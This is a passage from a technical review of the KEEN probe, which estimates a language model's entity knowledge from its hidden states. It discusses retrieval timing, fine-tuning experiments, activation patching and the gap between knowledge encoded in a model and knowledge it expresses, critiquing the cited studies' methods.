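They tested the new system on MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked facts, and measured F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. With a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, F1 was 48.7% without retrieval and 59.4% with one search at the start. Searching after every sentence of reasoning raised it to 65.4% with an average of 3.4 searches, while the new system reached 71.2% with 1.8. When random scores replaced the uncertainty signals, F1 fell to 62.7% with the same number of searches, so much of the gain came from the timing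 of the searches.

Badly timed retrieval could also do harm. In 31% of the cases where retrieval made the reasoning worse, the documents arrived while the model was still exploring possible approaches, and in 18% they contradicted well-supported reasoning.

Some systems treat retrieval as one of several actions. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) describes a system that can also rewrite the search query, verify a claim, answer, stop or abstain, and that updates its choice as evidence comes in. In agents, the model itself usually decides whether to search, so a KEEN score would be at most one input to that decision.

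An entity-level input may be useful, since removing the entity-coverage signal from Guo and colleagues' system lowered F1 by 2.1 percentage points. That signal treats sparse coverage in the documents as a sign that the model lacks knowledge, whereas KEEN is meant to estimate the model's knowledge from its hidden states. A developer with access to those states could replace the signal with the KEEN score for each entity that comes up during reasoning and test whether the answers improve.

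## Choosing entities for fine-tuning and checking what was learned

KEEN scores could also guide further training. A developer would score a large set of entities and fine-tune the model on text about those with the lowest scores. Gottesman and Geva describe this as finding "holes" in the model's knowledge. They examined what the probe's weights respond to and whether scores rise after training, but they didn't test whether training on low-scoring entities works better than training on others.

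### What the probe's weights show

The basic probe's weights are hard to interpret because each one applies to an unlabelled number in a hidden state. Gottesman and Geva therefore built a version that uses tokens. A language model converts the hidden state at its last layer into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. Vocabulary projection applies the same conversion to hidden states from earlier layers. The new probe scales and averages the token scores from the usual three layers, then learns one weight per token. If "Senator" has a positive weight, entities whose hidden states give "Senator" a higher score get a higher KEEN score.

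On all six models, this version's correlation with QA accuracy is within 0.01 of the basic probe's. But it has 30,000 to 50,000 weights, too many to read, so the researchers kept the 50 tokens with the largest weights, positive or negative, and trained a new probe on those alone. This lowered the correlation by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the model. On four of the six models, the 50-token probe does worse than the self-attention baseline. The abstract calls the interpretable variant "equally performant", but this is true only of the full version.

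These are some of the influential tokens that Gottesman and Geva list:

| Model | Positive weight | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Senator, Players, Statistical, Quantum | lys, imi, dep, circadian |
| Vicuna 13B | athlet, kick, GitHub, Movie | istema, ppings, ja, hurt |

The positive tokens suggest clusters of knowledge about politics, sport, software and film. Many of the negative tokens are fragments, numbers or abbreviations. Gottesman and Geva suggest that the hidden states of little-known entities contain less content, which would explain the fragments. However, they chose these examples from a longer list, and even the chosen examples include ordinary words such as "circadian", "hurt" and "book".

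The tokens may also mark topics with easier questions. A high score for "Senator" probably indicates a politician, and a model can often guess a politician's occupation or citizenship. A film's screenwriter or composer is harder to guess. So the token weights don't show how much of KEEN's correlation comes from recognising the type of entity. Testing the probe on politicians alone would help measure this.

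The individual weights are also less informative than they look, because many different sets of weights would produce exactly the same KEEN scores. The probe has 30,000 or more weights, but the model calculates all the token scores from three hidden states with at most about 5,000 numbers each. Which tokens get large weights therefore depends partly on the training procedure.

As a further check, Gottesman and Geva compared entities for which the model got every question right with those for which it got every question wrong. Negative tokens tended to rank above positive ones for the entities it got wrong, and below them for those it got right. But any probe that predicts accuracy from these tokens should produce roughly this pattern, so the pattern doesn't show what the tokens mean.

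*Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that a model's knowledge is clustered. The study measured how much five models knew about entities in five knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts). A model's levels of knowledge about two entities were more similar when the entities were linked than when they were paired at random. In one graph, the model knew a group of countries well and a group of historical football players and events poorly. Some of this similarity is built into the measure, because the fact that links two entities counts towards both of their scores.

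### Fine-tuning on one entity at a time

To test whether the score changes with a model's knowledge, Gottesman and Geva took 20 entities from their test set and fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA2 7B on each. They trained each copy for 100 passes over selected paragraphs from the entity's Wikipedia page, then calculated new scores with the probe they had trained on the original model.

The fine-tuning experiment used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is a 4,096 × r matrix and A is an r × 4,096 matrix. With r set to 64, B and A together have about 0.5 million numbers to train. In this experiment, LoRA trained less than 0.5% as many numbers as the model has weights.

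For the 20 entities, QA accuracy rose by an average of 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18. These averages are close, but they don't show whether the entities that gained most in accuracy also gained most in score. The experiment also had no control for familiarity, so the score might have risen just as much if the model had trained on text that repeated each entity's name but contained none of the answers.

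Gottesman and Geva also checked 256 other entities after each round of training. The model's accuracy on these fell, but their KEEN scores stayed roughly constant. (In the introduction, the researchers write instead that these scores "tend to decrease".) The constant scores conflict with the claim that KEEN faithfully reflects changes in knowledge, at least if knowledge means the ability to answer questions. Gottesman and Geva suggested that the hidden states still contained the information but the model no longer recalled it.

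### Recovering lost answers by patching

In the October 2024 version of the paper, they tested this explanation with activation patching, which copies hidden states from one place in a model's computation to another to see what changes. They used one copy of LLaMA2 7B, fine-tuned on the Wikipedia page about Adil Shamoo, and picked 85 other entities for which accuracy had fallen by at least 5% while the KEEN score had stayed constant or risen.

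The researchers took hidden states from layers 20 to 23 of the fine-tuned model and inserted them at layer 30, near the end of the computation. They used the original model as the target in one test and the fine-tuned model itself in the other. If the target model then answered correctly, the information must have survived in the fine-tuned model's middle layers, and the failure must have occurred in later layers.

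Gottesman and Geva list results for 18 of the 85 entities. Fine-tuning had cut average accuracy on these from 0.52 to 0.18. Patching raised it to 0.56 in the original model and 0.48 in the fine-tuned one. The clearest example is an entity called The Deep:

| Measure for The Deep | Value |
|---|---|
| KEEN score before fine-tuning | 0.51 |
| KEEN score after fine-tuning | 0.52 |
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 0.71 |
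| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 0.00 |
| Accuracy after patching into the original model | 0.71 |
| Accuracy after patching into the fine-tuned model | 0.71 |

The method probably exaggerates the recovery. A question counted as correct if patching from any of the four layers gave the right answer, so the patched model had four chances. For seven of the 18 listed entities, patching into the original model gave higher accuracy than before fine-tuning. For the entity "Recovery", accuracy fell from 0.17 to 0.00 after fine-tuning and rose to 0.67 after patching. A fairer comparison would also give the unpatched models four attempts, for example with four differently worded prompts.

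The original model can also answer many of these questions without help, so it may have supplied some of the recovered answers in that test. Patching within the fine-tuned model avoids this problem, and it restored most of the lost accuracy among the listed entities. But all the results come from one fine-tuned model, and the researchers chose entities whose scores and accuracy had diverged. These results show that knowledge can survive fine-tuning in a form that the model doesn't express, but they don't show how often this happens.

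The KEEN score can overstate how accurately a fine-tuned model answers questions. The Deep scores 0.52 even though the model now gets every question about it wrong, so a system that uses the score to decide when to retrieve could let the model answer from memory. Developers should test a fine-tuned model with questions about a sample of entities and retrain the probe if its scores no longer match the model's accuracy.

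### How fine-tuning can hide facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a possible explanation for the mismatch. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new biographies that overlapped with only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, even though the old facts never reappeared, and then slowly declined.

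The researchers used a simplified model to trace the collapse to a shift of all the old hidden states in the same direction. The shift favoured the answers in the new data but left the differences between the old facts mostly intact. When the researchers subtracted this shift in the model trained on biographies, the collapse disappeared. The slower decline came from changes to individual facts, which built up over time and caused lasting loss.

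A shared shift could leave KEEN scores almost unchanged. If the vector z for every entity moves by the same vector s, the probe's weighted sum becomes

θ·(z + s) = θ·z + θ·s.

Every entity's sum changes by the same amount, θ·s. If that amount is close to 0, the scores barely change even though the model can no longer produce the answers. Training 100 times on a single Wikipedia page might well cause a shift of this kind, but Gottesman and Geva did not measure one.

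### Encoded and expressed knowledge

Patching shows a gap between the knowledge encoded in a model's hidden states and the knowledge expressed in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) cite KEEN's fine-tuning result as a hint of such a gap and set out to measure it without fine-tuning the models. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers from a model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones and defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher.

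The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, it gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. There were two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of these pairs, while a linear probe on its hidden states did so in all eight.

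Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe measured 40% more knowledge on average than the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is stronger evidence of encoded facts than a KEEN score, because the probe has to pick out a particular answer, whereas a KEEN score could be high just because the entity is familiar.

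*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar gap for economic statistics. Linear models trained on a language model's hidden states, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often gave better estimates than the language model's text answers.

The gap also appears in larger models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the preceding text from the Wikipedia page. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both from 2025, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. The definitions widen this gap somewhat, because a fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions about the fact correctly.

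A low KEEN score may mean that the model lacks facts about an entity or that it can't retrieve them, because KEEN learns from QA accuracy, which doesn't distinguish the two. Adding text about the entity to the training data should help if the facts are missing, but if the model has them and can't retrieve them, letting it reason may be enough. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly. In the leading models, the gap between popular and obscure facts was only a few percentage points for encoding but often more than 25 points for recall. Many of the gaps in knowledge that KEEN finds in such models could therefore be failures of recall.

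Fine-tuning can also create new recall failures. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two copies of a small model the same invented facts, all written as statements such as "The capital of X is Y". One copy had previously trained on other facts written only as statements, while the other had also trained on questions, dialogues and other formats. Both could complete the statements almost perfectly. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a format neither had trained on, the first copy got 0.0% right and the second 97.7%.

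The researchers then took the hidden state just before the answer in a successful prompt and copied it into the failing prompt, which raised accuracy from 0.0% to 96.3%. Replacing the hidden state at the entity's name had no effect. KEEN uses only the hidden state at the name, so it would probably miss this kind of failure. Gottesman and Geva also trained the model on Wikipedia text and tested it with questions, so the 0.16 rise in accuracy may understate what it learned.

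### Low-scoring entities as training targets

Nobody appears to have tested whether fine-tuning on entities with low KEEN scores beats choosing entities at random. A fair test would compare equal amounts of training on the lowest-scoring entities, a random set and the least-viewed entities on Wikipedia. It would measure both the gain on the chosen entities and any loss on the rest.

The closest experiment is by Sahu and colleagues, who estimated an entity's score from its name and its neighbours in a knowledge graph instead of from hidden states. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 4,000 facts per graph. They tested the model directly on 20% of these facts, trained the estimator on the results, and chose the other 80% from facts about entities with low estimated scores.

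| Average over five graphs and two models | Random choice | Graph-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen facts that the model didn't know | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Held-out facts recognised after fine-tuning | 60.5% | 67.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the models recognised 49.9% of the held-out facts. The graph-based choice beat random choice in eight of the ten combinations of graph and model.

The improvement in finding unknown facts is modest, and the gain on held-out facts is hard to interpret. Sahu and colleagues tested the model's knowledge by asking whether statements were true or false, but all the statements were true, so a model that always answered "true" would get a perfect score. The held-out facts also shared no entities with the training facts, so the model couldn't have learned them directly. Fine-tuning may simply have made it more likely to answer "true".

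The facts a model knows least may be the slowest to teach. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B the identifiers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the identifier if at least one was correct. The model learned identifiers with latent knowledge in an average of 2.9 passes through the data, compared with 11.4 for the others. After 20 passes, it had learned 98.4% of those with latent knowledge and 69.7% of those without. Identifiers are arbitrary codes, so ordinary facts may behave differently. But if the pattern holds for ordinary facts, entities with middling KEEN scores could give a larger gain than the lowest-scoring ones when the training budget is small.

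Teaching a model unknown facts can also damage its existing knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. As the model learned the unknown facts, its accuracy on other, previously known facts fell by about 15 percentage points. Training only on known facts caused no such decline. A method that picks out unknown facts for fine-tuning could therefore increase forgetting.

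New facts about invented entities with realistic names caused much more forgetting as the number of facts grew, while even a million facts about entities named with random codes caused almost none. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones when the model represents their entities in similar ways. Real low-scoring entities have ordinary names, so new facts about them would probably cause this interference.

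Self-distillation reduced the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The method keeps a copy of the model from early in training and penalises the model for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. A developer who trains on low-scoring entities would probably need a safeguard like this, as well as direct questions about other entities to check for forgetting. KEEN scores alone could fail to show the damage, as they did in LLaMA2.

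### Tracing knowledge to the training data

A developer who has the original training data can also search it for poorly covered entities. In LMEnt, a set of models and annotated training data from 2025, Gottesman and colleagues marked where entities appear in English Wikipedia. They combined each page's links with programs that identify names and work out what words like "he" or "the team" refer to. A search for Buffalo, New York, therefore also finds passages that call it "the Queen City" and can leave out those where "Buffalo" means the football team. They trained 12 models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on this text and saved about 4,000 intermediate versions.

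The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer of a question predicted accuracy better than Wikipedia page views did. This count would therefore be a stronger baseline than page views for choosing what to train on. It also applies to individual facts, whereas KEEN gives one score per entity. But frequency doesn't fully determine what a model knows. During training, the largest model forgot some facts that appeared more than 1,000 times and learned others that appeared fewer than 10 times.

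None of the LMEnt experiments uses KEEN, but LMEnt's saved model versions would allow a better test of what the KEEN score measures. Researchers could compare an entity's score just before and after a model trains on passages about it, separating passages that contain the tested facts from those that only mention the name. If the score rose equally in both cases, it would be measuring familiarity more than knowledge of facts. The models are small, and the 1-billion-parameter version answers only 7.4% of PopQA questions correctly, so the test would have to focus on questions whose subject and answer often appear together, where its accuracy is 66%.
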